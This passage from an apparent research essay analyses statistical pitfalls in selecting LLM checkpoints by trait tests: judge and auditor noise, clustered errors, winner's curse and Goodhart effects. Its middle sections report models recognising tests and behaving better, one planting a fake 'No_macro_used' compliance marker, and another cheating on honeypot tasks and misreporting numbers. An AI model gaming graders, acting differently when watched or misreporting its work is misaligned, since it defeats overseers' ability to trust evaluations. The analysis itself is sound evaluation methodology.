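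A developer could avoid this visible noise by giving every checkpoint the same questions in the same order. The scores would then look stable, but each would still include that checkpoint's reaction to the chosen order and wording. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) suggests that such reactions differ between models. Rewording the prompt changed the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini relatively little but affected other models more, in some cases only in certain languages. The researchers used the two prompts at different times, so model updates may explain some of the difference.

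Scores can also drift in one direction over a long conversation. In the eating-disorder simulations, scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves hardly changed between turns 6 and 18, while observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell. Repeating a short test many times would give a precise score for short conversations but would not detect this drift.

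### Judges and automated audits

Judges agree better on some traits than on others. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) had four judge models rate simulated people seeking help. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of variance in ratings that reflects differences between the people rated), was 0.71 for a single judge and 0.91 for the average of all four. A single judge reached 0.87 on Big Five traits but only 0.49 on reactance (resistance to being told what to do). Scale AI says a panel of three judges with differently worded instructions cut the variance of its results by at least half.

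Changing the judge model may matter little when scores are averaged over many dialogues. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) scored the same dialogues with Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini, and the averages over 20 dialogues differed only slightly.

In an automated audit, the model that conducts the conversation is another source of noise. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured repeatability with SimpleAudit, in which one model questions the target and another grades the conversation. They ran eight Norwegian safety scenarios ten times per configuration and scored each run from 0 to 100. For ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, while averages of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. They concluded that ten runs bring the score to within about a point.

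The figure of 0.9 is misleading because it compares an average of nine runs with an average of ten that includes the same nine. Leaving out one of ten runs moves the average by a ninth of that run's deviation. The average deviation is 8.3 points, and a ninth of that is 0.9. If the runs are independent and roughly normal, this deviation implies a standard deviation of about 11 points for one run and 3.5 for the average of ten. A second set of ten runs could easily average several points higher or lower than the first.

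More runs under the same settings do not remove errors that come from the settings. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, running about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and condition. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor an example codebase to draw on lowered the target's average score for reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks) from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. In another pairing, transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1.

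These shifts differed between candidates, so they could change the ranking. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score to about a quarter for DeepSeek V4 Flash and more than tripled them for Grok 4.5. Slater and colleagues treat the results for individual pairs as descriptive, and each condition had only 20 audits. Still, a developer who uses only one auditor prompt can't tell whether another would have changed the checkpoints' ranking.

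Gautam and colleagues reached a similar view about auditors, finding that different auditors changed the differences between models. They think reliable judges disagree mostly about the general level of scores, so their disagreement largely cancels when models are compared, but they did not measure how much of it cancels.

The training seed fixes the random choices made during training, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce models with somewhat different traits. If the developer is choosing between the finished models, this is a true difference in T that the test should detect. It becomes noise when the developer is comparing recipes, and only training each recipe several times will average it out. Tosato, Gautam, Slater and their colleagues tested finished models, so their results do not show how large this variation is.

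### Standard errors when items come in clusters

The standard error of a candidate's average score estimates how much that average would typically vary if the developer reran the test with new items. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, assumes that the items are independent. Trait tests often break this assumption, for example by using several conversations based on one scenario. A candidate that is cold in one of these conversations is likely to be cold in the others.

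Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. Apart from a small-sample correction, it amounts to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}} \Big(\sum_{\text{items in cluster}} (\text{item score} - \text{average})\Big)^2}.$$

Suppose a judge rates a checkpoint's warmth in three conversations for each of four scenarios and gives 8, 8, 7; 6, 5, 6; 7, 7, 8; and 5, 6, 5. The average is 6.5. The deviations from that average sum to 3.5, −2.5, 2.5 and −3.5 in the four scenarios. The squares of these four sums add up to 37, so the standard error, allowing for correlation within scenarios, is √37/12, or 0.51. Treating the 12 ratings as independent would give 0.34.

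On three real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the usual ones. The clustered formula becomes unreliable with few clusters, and four is far too few for a real test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against error bars based on a normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) shows how much clustering can matter in an audit. It compared a base model with four variants trained on differently filtered data, using 1,500 Petri audits of each. Average scores for concerning behaviour ranged from 2.82 to 3.04 on a 1-to-10 scale. Each model's audits covered only 15 types of failure, with 100 starting instructions for each type, and the paper acknowledges that scores cluster by type.

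With equal clusters of m items and a correlation ρ between items in the same cluster, the clustered standard error is about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the usual one. Suppose the differences between two of the five models on matched audits have a standard deviation of 2 points and ρ is 0.05. The usual standard error is 2/√1500, or 0.05, which makes the largest difference, 0.22 between the base model and one of the variants, look decisive. The clustered standard error is 0.13, so a difference of 0.22 could well be due to chance. Doubling the number of instructions per type would lower the clustered standard error only to 0.12, while doubling the number of types would lower it to 0.09.

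### Why reliability drops among sibling checkpoints

A test's reliability depends on how much the candidates truly differ as well as on the test itself. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and a shorter one under 1,250 prompt variations, which combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. They measured how consistently the items for each trait agreed. For Flan-PaLM 62B, which is trained to follow instructions, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base version, one of these measures, Cronbach's alpha, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

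These figures measure how well the questionnaire distinguishes between prompted profiles within one model, not whether it can tell two checkpoints apart. The four-judge study has the same limitation because its simulated people had different personalities. Gautam and colleagues attribute the largest share of variance to the target model, but half of their targets were versions with refusal behaviour removed, which made the differences unusually large.

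*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also found high reliability, with intraclass correlations of at least 0.85 for questionnaires about specific behaviours across different models given personas. But scores do not always differ much between models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes widely spread Big Five profiles, so some models do score differently, but the spread does not show how much of the variance these differences explain. Some of the differences may not reflect the trait, since *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*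 (2026) attributes most of the variation between 56 models to response bias, an error that can recur when models are retested.

Checkpoints from one run probably differ even less. In the table, the random error stays at 3 points, as in the earlier warmth example, and only the standard deviation of T shrinks. In each row, the developer picks the best of 20 independent candidates.

| SD of true warmth | Reliability | Winner's true lead over the mean | Selection gap |
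|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (very different models) | 0.92 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 (near-identical checkpoints) | 0.03 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

The same test, with the same noise, has a reliability of 0.92 in the first row and 0.03 in the last. A developer who took the 0.92 from a published study and applied it to near-identical checkpoints would expect most of the winner's lead to be real, but nearly all of it would be luck.

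The five averages in *Alignment Forecasting* have a standard deviation of 0.08 points on a scale from 1 to 10, including noise, which suggests how little related models can differ. The order of the variants was also unstable. The variant trained on data filtered by forecasts scored slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered data in audits of up to 30 turns, but slightly worse in audits of 10 turns. Coverage in the shorter audits was uneven, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. Slater and colleagues saw a similar effect of narrow range when their judges rated how realistic the scenarios were. Agreement was at most 0.15, where 1 is perfect, which they attribute to most ratings lying close together.

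### How many candidates really compete

The gap formula assumes independent candidates, but neighbouring checkpoints differ by a limited number of training updates, so they are likely to share much of their trait level and some of their errors. Anything they all share raises or lowers every score together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint is selected.

Suppose any two of 20 checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, both in true warmth and in error. Only a fifth of each variance is then specific to a checkpoint, so the standard deviations of the checkpoint-specific parts are √0.2, or about 0.45, times the full ones. The winner's expected score is therefore 0.45 × 1.87 = 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as for the best of three independent candidates (0.85).

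The result is different if the checkpoints share traits but not errors. Random decoding gives each checkpoint's score an independent error, however similar the models are. The next table uses the warmth example, with standard deviations of 2 for the trait and 3 for the error.

| 20 checkpoints | Winner's true lead | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent traits and errors | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| Traits and errors both correlated at 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
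| Traits correlated at 0.8, errors independent | 0.5 | 5.4 |

In the last row, the 20 models are nearly equal in the trait but have independent measurement errors, so the developer's choice depends largely on chance. Saving checkpoints more often would therefore add few meaningfully different models to choose from, but could still increase the gap. No single effective number of candidates describes this case, because the 20 checkpoints are equivalent to only a few independent candidates in the trait but to 20 in measurement error.

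A correlation of 0.8 between every pair is a simplification, since checkpoints saved close together should resemble each other more than distant ones. If the developer calculates the standard deviation of the scores from the 20 checkpoints, it already excludes any error they all share, so reducing N as well would correct for that error twice and make the estimated gap too small.

The number of candidates can also be larger than it appears. If a developer scores 20 independent checkpoints but reports only a comparison of the best three, the winner was still chosen from 20. In the warmth example its gap is 4.7 points, but a reader who knew of only three candidates would calculate 2.1. Trying three system prompts with each checkpoint raises the number of scores to choose from to 60.

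Reruns count as extra candidates if the developer keeps the best result. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, testing a single checkpoint three times and reporting the highest score overstates its warmth by an average of 3 × 0.85, or about 2.5 points. Averaging the three scores would avoid this bias and reduce the noise.

Automated research can make the hidden number of candidates large. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that each try to fix one alignment failure. Over many iterations, an agent proposes a training method, trains a model for about 30 minutes and tries to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Anthropic reports results for the best methods across ten failures. Each of these methods had competed with earlier attempts, and reusing a benchmark over many rounds creates further problems. Anthropic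 then tested the best methods on a held-out benchmark and in Petri audits.

A checkpoint that the developer drops because of a low warmth score counts toward N, even if the developer deletes it the same day. If the developer drops a checkpoint because its training crashed, before looking at its warmth score, it adds nothing to N because it could not have been chosen for its warmth.

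## How selection favours candidates that exploit the test

Stable error, B, helps a candidate win just as luck does, but retesting the winner does not remove it. An exploiting candidate is one with a large stable error that raises its score, whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to exploit the test.

### How the winner's lead divides

If T, B and E are normal and independent of one another, each supplies a part of the winner's lead in proportion to its variance. The reasoning is the same as for the expected trait at a given score. The covariance of T with the score is Var(T), that of B is Var(B) and that of E is Var(E). The developer chooses by the score alone, so for each of the three parts X,

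$$\text{expected part of the lead due to } X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+\mathrm{Var}(E)} \times \text{lead}.$$

The fraction for T is the reliability, r. Suppose that T and B each have a variance of 4 and E has a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of 3, and the highest-scoring of 20 independent candidates scores an average of 3 × 1.87, or 5.6, points above the mean.

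| Part of the score | Variance | Share of the lead | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True trait, T | 4 | 4/9 | 2.5 |
| Stable error, B | 4 | 4/9 | 2.5 |
| Random error, E | 1 | 1/9 | 0.6 |

A developer who suspects that the winner was lucky can test it again. The new score will still be about 5.0 points above the mean, because retesting removes only the 0.6 points that came from luck. The retest therefore reproduces 89% of the lead, although only 44% of the lead is real. This result shows that the winner wasn't just lucky, but the developer could easily mistake it for evidence that the model has as much of the trait as its score indicates.

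About one candidate in ten has a stable error of 2.5 points or more. Among candidates that score 5.6 points above the mean, about half have an error that large, and about 95% have at least some stable error in their favour. The same figures apply to the true trait, since the two variances are equal. Selection by this test therefore favours candidates whose scores are inflated by stable error as much as it favours candidates with a strong trait.

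Retesting every candidate before choosing helps only a little. Even if the developer averaged enough tests to eliminate E, the winner's true lead would rise only from 2.5 to 2.6 points, and its measured lead would still include another 2.6 points of stable error, B. Halving the standard deviation of B would raise the true lead to 3.0 points.

### Rare exploiting candidates among the top scores

When all the parts are normal, the shares in the table stay the same however many candidates the developer compares. They change if most candidates have no stable error and a few have a large one. Suppose that 5% of candidates carry a bonus of 2 standard deviations and are otherwise like the rest. Scores are measured from the mean of the ordinary candidates, in units of their standard deviation. Among candidates that score above a threshold c, the share with the bonus is

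$$\frac{0.05\,[1-\Phi(c-2)]}{0.05\,[1-\Phi(c-2)] + 0.95\,[1-\Phi(c)]},$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

| Threshold | Ordinary candidates that pass | Exploiting candidates that pass | Exploiting share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 15.9% | 84% | 22% |
| 2 SD | 2.3% | 50% | 54% |
| 3 SD | 0.13% | 16% | 86% |

A stricter threshold removes candidates of both kinds, but it removes a much larger share of the ordinary ones. When the threshold is 1 SD above the average for ordinary candidates, an exploiting candidate is about five times as likely to pass as an ordinary one. At 3 SD, it is nearly 120 times as likely, because it has to score only 1 SD above the average for its own kind, while an ordinary candidate has to score 3 SD above.

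Best-of-N selection has the same effect as N grows. If each candidate has a 5% chance of carrying the bonus, the winner carries it 18% of the time with 5 candidates, 42% with 20 and 76% with 100. So a developer who tests more candidates to find a better model also becomes more likely to select one with an inflated score.

The winner may still be better than average. Suppose that half of the variance in ordinary candidates' scores comes from the trait. At a score of 3, an ordinary candidate's true lead averages 1.5, while an exploiting candidate's averages 0.5. A developer who can't tell them apart should expect a true lead of 0.76 at a score of 3, only slightly more than the 0.72 expected at a score of 2. The growing share of exploiting candidates cancels almost all of the gain. With a larger bonus from exploiting the test, the expected trait can fall as the score rises.

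### Faking on personality tests in hiring

Employers who hire by personality test met this problem long before language models existed, because applicants know which answers look good and some exaggerate. *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) compared job applicants with people who already held jobs. The applicants distorted their answers more, and some did so much more than others. When an employer hires a smaller fraction of applicants, those who distort most make up a larger share of the people hired.

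In *Faking and Selection* (2003), Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton gave people a questionnaire on achievement motivation and then a task. One group had an incentive to score well on the questionnaire, and a control group did not. When the researchers selected only the small fraction of people with the highest scores, people with the incentive were more likely to be chosen. Those chosen from the incentive group also performed worse on the task, on average, than those chosen from the control group.

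Other research at the time of the 1998 study suggested that faking had little effect on a test's predictive validity, the correlation between its scores and later performance. Both findings can be true. In the example with the 2 SD bonus, the correlation between score and trait falls only modestly, from 0.71 among ordinary candidates to 0.65 once the 5% of exploiting candidates join them, yet exploiting candidates make up most of the scores above 2 SD. A developer who checks a trait test by correlating its scores with a better measure across many models could therefore get a reassuring result even if the test fails among the top scores.

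The comparison between job applicants and checkpoints requires only that the test consistently inflates some candidates' scores more than others'. Applicants fake on purpose, but checkpoints don't have to for the comparison to hold.

### How a candidate comes to exploit a test it never saw

Training changes many of a model's habits at once, and most of them have nothing to do with the trait the developer later measures. Two checkpoints can differ because they were trained on different batches of data, started from different random numbers, or had different amounts of coding practice. Some of these differences happen to raise a trait score. A developer who produces several candidates and keeps the one with the best score can therefore select for them without training any candidate on the test.

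Keeping tests separate from training removes only one source of candidates that exploit the test. Anthropic says that the assessments in its alignment report on Claude Mythos Preview, except for the review of behaviour during training, use none of the tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs that it uses in training. A snapshot can still happen to have a manner that the judge rates highly.

A small amount of training can teach a model to agree with users' mistakes. For *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models on about 20 examples in which a user gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. In every example the user was right and the model confirmed the answer. Afterwards the models also confirmed wrong answers, in 78% of cases on average. The researchers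 intended this result and excluded runs in which the training failed to produce the behaviour. A checkpoint that had picked up the same habit from ordinary data might well seem warm to a judge that couldn't check the arithmetic.

### The forms of stable error in trait tests

Several response habits can distort questionnaire scores. The simplest is a tendency to agree with any item. If all ten items of a warmth questionnaire describe warm behaviour, a checkpoint that adds half a point of agreement to every answer gets an average score half a point too high. If five of the items instead describe cold behaviour and the developer reverses their scores, the habit raises five item scores and lowers the other five, so its effects cancel out.

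Habits in using the scale are harder to cancel. Suppose that two equally warm checkpoints rate themselves from 1 to 5. One answers 4 to warm items and 2 to cold ones, which gives a warmth score of 4 after the cold items are reversed. The other tends to choose the ends of the scale, so it answers 5 and 1 and scores 5. Since nearly every chat model will describe itself as more warm than cold, a tendency toward extreme answers raises the score just as more warmth would. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* attributed most of the variation between 56 models to response bias, which suggests that such habits can affect scores more than the traits do.

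Socially desirable answering, the tendency to choose answers that make a good impression, has received the most study. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that the Big Five scores of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2 all shifted towards the desirable end when a prompt contained ten questions instead of one. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey with more than 90% accuracy. Telling a model that it was taking a personality survey shifted its scores in a similar way, even with a single question, and paraphrasing the items did not reduce the bias. These models are now old, but the results connect desirable answering with recognising the test.

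Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented personas with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered the same 60 statements twice in the role of each persona, once told to be honest and once told to make the best possible impression. They measured the shift in each trait as the average change in its estimate divided by the standard deviation of the changes across personas. On ordinary rating scales, trait estimates shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, by amounts comparable to those in studies of people told to fake.

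The researchers also presented the same statements in pairs, matching each with an equally desirable one about a different trait and asking which was more accurate, so that neither answer was plainly the flattering one. In this format, only 4 of the 45 changes remained significant. The estimates also followed the personas' true profiles somewhat less closely, although the format collected half as many answers.

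Telling a model to fake is a stress test that nobody runs on a checkpoint before release. The more useful finding for selection is that models differed in how much their scores shifted and in how much of the shift remained in the paired format, with no consistent relation to model size. The wrong candidate can win only if candidates differ in these ways. But Okada and colleagues compared finished models from three companies, which probably differ more than sibling checkpoints do.

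The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models' answers to direct questions about their values left out less desirable ones, such as hedonism, but that those values appeared in answers to indirect prompts set in a context. A developer who replaces a questionnaire with judged conversations may therefore remove some of the bias towards desirable answers but introduce the judge's biases.

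Judges can reward wording instead of conduct. An episode from the training of Mythos Preview shows the kind of habit that could raise a judge's ratings. The model had to complete a task without macros. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable named No_macro_used, set to True, at the top of its script. Anthropic examined the episode with an activation verbalizer, a tool that turns a model's internal activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. The descriptions referred to a compliance marker meant to signal something to checkers, but the model's written reasoning contained nothing of the kind. Anthropic calls such episodes rare and did not test whether these internal states caused the behaviour. If a habit like this carried over from coding to conversation, a checkpoint that had more of it could get higher ratings by claiming to be honest or to care about the user.

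### Behaving better when a test is recognised

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

The rate of test awareness depends heavily on what counts as one transcript. Anthropic applied the activation verbalizer at the start of the model's turns and had a judge look for signs of test awareness, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing openly. Awareness appeared in 7.6% of individual turns, usually without any mention in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. When an investigator rewinds a session, this creates another branch, which the model experiences as a separate conversation. About 29% of these branches contained unspoken awareness. Most complete investigations also contained some, although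 Anthropic thinks this is partly because some of them end with a more open discussion of the evaluation. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed awareness.

Awareness of being tested distorts a model's score only if it changes the model's behaviour, so its effect on behaviour matters more than how often it occurs. Anthropic's evidence on this effect is mixed. Alignment scores in scenarios that provoked a lot of awareness, such as threats of shutdown, were not obviously different from those in other scenarios. But when researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in an early version of the model, its misaligned behaviour in audits increased moderately.

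The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention. Suppressing awareness caused the largest increase in cooperation with users' attempts at misuse. Deception rose slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Suppressing unrelated patterns had smaller effects or none, which makes it less likely that the change came from intervening at all. Even with awareness suppressed, the early version misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did under normal conditions, so awareness does not explain its better audit results.

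More recent rates are higher, but Anthropic measured them differently, so they can't be compared with the 29% to work out how fast awareness has grown since Mythos Preview. According to cheema, 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for awareness in the review with interpretability tools, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema adds that confusing wording in the system card makes even the 43% hard to interpret, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

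Other developers' models show the same tendency. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's newest frontier model is also much more aware of evaluations, with evidence in both directions on whether this affects its results. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always verbalise.

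Test awareness contributes to B when candidates differ in it. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share a of conversations, recognition improves its rating by d points, and it almost never suspects a test in real use. Its score is then too high by a × d. If d is one point, for illustration, models that recognise the test in 43% and 32% of conversations would have stable errors of 0.43 and 0.32. The difference of 0.11 on a ten-point scale is larger than 0.08, the standard deviation of the average scores of the five related models in *Alignment Forecasting*.

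In an informal experiment, two successive models responded very differently to being told that they were being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task that offers an easy and detectable way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the companion model to Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

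On a set of such honeypot tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%, so a developer choosing by this score would clearly choose Fable 5.2. However, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and it misreported the numbers used in some of its solutions. In peralice's view, it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. That would make much of its lead a stable error, which adding more honeypots of the same kind would not remove. The work took a couple of days, and peralice tried the added line in one environment and calls the results very tentative.

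### Evidence from choosing among a model's answers

High scores do not always go with more bad behaviour. Africa and Mani's study is mainly about consistency training, which trains a model to give similar outputs when the prompt or sampling method changes. Some versions generate several answers to a prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and train the model on it. The score may be the probability the model assigns to the answer or a rating from a separate ranking model.

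Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is misaligned. Africa and Mani prove that if η never falls as s rises, choosing the highest-scoring of k answers is at least as likely to give a misaligned answer as choosing one at random, and this risk never falls as k grows. If η never rises with s, choosing the highest-scoring answer is at most as risky as choosing at random, and the risk never rises as k grows. Both results follow because the highest of k scores tends to rise with k. The enrichment calculation uses the same reasoning, with candidates that exploit the test in place of misaligned answers.

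They then estimated the curve for models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. They sorted the answers into ten groups by score and found that the misalignment rate mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. In one typical case, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to cheat on its tasks, the rate ranged from 47% to 56%. In the example with a 2 SD bonus, by contrast, the share of exploiting candidates would rise from almost zero in the lowest tenth of scores to about 35% in the highest. Groups this large could still hide a steeper rise among the very highest scores.

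The effect on cheating did not steadily rise or fall as the number of answers per prompt increased from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Using a single answer worked best or nearly best. Africa and Mani conclude that training a model on its own outputs mattered more than choosing among them.

The paper misreads the curve for cheating in an 8-billion-parameter model, which it describes as an exception. The best-scoring answers on this curve were misaligned less often than the worst-scoring ones, so by the paper's own rule, choosing the best should reduce cheating. An appendix instead links the curve to an increase in cheating seen in larger models, probably because the groups are plotted from the highest scores to the lowest, which makes the line slope upwards.

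The results for sycophancy are less reassuring. Training models on single answers, with no scoring or selection, lowered their sycophancy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability raised it by 4.2 points, while choosing with a ranking model lowered it by 1.7. With a separately trained reward model as the scorer, sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 1.5 points. Africa and Mani attribute the increases partly to selection, but the score curves for sycophancy were also roughly flat, which by their own rule means selection should have little effect. The single answers were also sampled differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection.

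None of this evidence comes from tests on checkpoints. The candidates were answers by one model to one prompt, so they could not differ in the stable errors that belong to a whole model. The scores measured probability or general quality and were not meant to measure the misbehaviour in question. Candidates that exploit a test concentrate at the top only when their fault raises the score the developer uses. To learn whether that happens with trait scores, a developer would have to rank many checkpoints by a trait test and then measure the same trait in each by a method that does not share the test's faults.

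## When the best score comes with a worse trait

Under regressional Goodhart, the highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice, even though its score overstates the trait. That no longer holds under what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, where a score that tracks the trait well among ordinary candidates may track it poorly, or even inversely, among those with extreme scores. A developer who searches more widely for a high score can then end up with a model that has less of the trait.

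### A correlation that fails at the top

In his earlier discussion, Garrabrant illustrated this with a sampling exercise. Score and trait follow a normal distribution with a positive correlation, but no candidate can lie outside a circle around the average. Someone draws k candidates and picks the one with the highest score. At first, increasing k tends to raise both the score and the trait of the chosen candidate. With enough draws, however, the chosen candidate lies near the point on the circle with the highest score, where the trait is only average.

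Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 4 standard deviations. Without the circle, the expected trait would always be 0.8 times the score. With it, the expected trait is 1.6 at a score of 2, peaks at about 2.1 near a score of 2.9, and falls to 1.7 at 3.5 and 0.7 at 3.9. Only about one candidate in 2,000 scores above 3, so a correlation calculated from a few hundred models would not reveal the decline.

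Garrabrant applies the same idea to choosing basketball players by height. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Someone who checks a test on ordinary models and then uses it to pick an extreme one is extrapolating.

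### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The trait can also decline when the error has nothing to do with it, provided that very large errors are common enough. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas explained how in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). Let X be the whole error, B + E, and let f be the density of the trait among candidates. If X is independent of T, the candidates that score at least t have an expected trait of

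$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid T+X\ge t] = \frac{\int v\,f(v)\,P(X\ge t-v)\,dv}{\int f(v)\,P(X\ge t-v)\,dv}.$$

A candidate with trait v passes only if its error adds at least t − v points to its score. The formula therefore weights each trait level by the chance of an error that large.

When errors are normally distributed, a candidate with slightly more of the trait is much more likely to pass. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the error is standard normal. An average candidate, with a trait of 0, needs an error of at least 5. A candidate with a trait of 1 needs an error of at least 4, which is about 110 times as likely. This advantage grows as the threshold rises, so stricter selection keeps favouring candidates with more of the trait.

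Now suppose that errors follow a power law, with the chance of an error above x equal to 1/x³ for x above 1. The candidate with a trait of 1 is about twice as likely as the average one to pass a threshold of 5, but only 6% more likely to pass a threshold of 50. At high thresholds, passing depends almost entirely on having a huge error. As the threshold rises, the expected trait of those that pass therefore rises at first, then falls back towards the average.

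Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state exact conditions for both outcomes. Their paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, but two of its theorems concern simple selection above a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the trait and that the trait has a finite mean. In the favourable case, the trait also has no upper limit and the error has a light tail in the sense that

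$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{P(X>t+1)}{P(X>t)}=0 .$$

Each additional point of error is harder to get than the last, so the expected trait of the selected candidates increases without limit as the threshold rises.

In the unfavourable case, the error is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible. The trait must also have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, so that for some p > 1,

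$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{t^{p}\,P(T>t)}{P(X>t)}=0 .$$

The expected trait of the selected candidates then returns to the average of all candidates. A normally distributed trait with power-law error meets these conditions. If the trait has a much heavier tail than the error, the result reverses, and a very high score consists almost entirely of trait.

Some cases lie between the two theorems. If the trait v is standard normal and the error is exponential with a mean of 1, raising v by one point multiplies the chance of passing any high threshold by e. The expected trait then levels off at 1 standard deviation above the mean, and stricter selection no longer changes it.

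Kwa and Thomas call a return to the average "catastrophic". In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, they say they had in mind catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on a new task loses an old skill completely but does not become much worse than random at it. Error that is independent of the trait can't push the average trait of the selected candidates below the average of all candidates. Their follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), gives a short proof. Among candidates with the same error x, those that pass the threshold t have a trait of at least t − x, and removing the bottom of a distribution can't lower its average. Since this is true for every x, it is also true for all passing candidates together.

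How soon the decline begins depends on the distributions of trait and error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a trait spread evenly between 0 and 1 with power-law error, and found that selection became counterproductive once the selected fraction fell below roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and trait. For a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. When they gave the trait a power-law tail too, thinner than the error's, the rule gave a limit of about one candidate in 256, but the decline began only at about one in four million. The rule's accuracy therefore depends too much on the shape of the distributions for it to guide the choice of checkpoints.

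### An example with rare large errors

These theorems apply as the threshold rises without limit, but a developer compares perhaps 10 or 200 candidates. Over that range, the winner's trait can decline even when the theorems imply that it will eventually rise. For example, suppose T is standard normal, 1% of candidates have an error of +10, and the rest have none. The error has a variance of 0.99, so the test's reliability is 1/1.99, or 0.50. The last column of the table shows what the winner's trait would be if the error were normal with the same variance.

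| Candidates | Chance that the winner has the error | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected trait | Expected trait with normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.4 | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 18% | 3.4 | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 39% | 5.4 | 1.42 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.4 | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| 200 | 87% | 9.5 | 0.83 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 11.5 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

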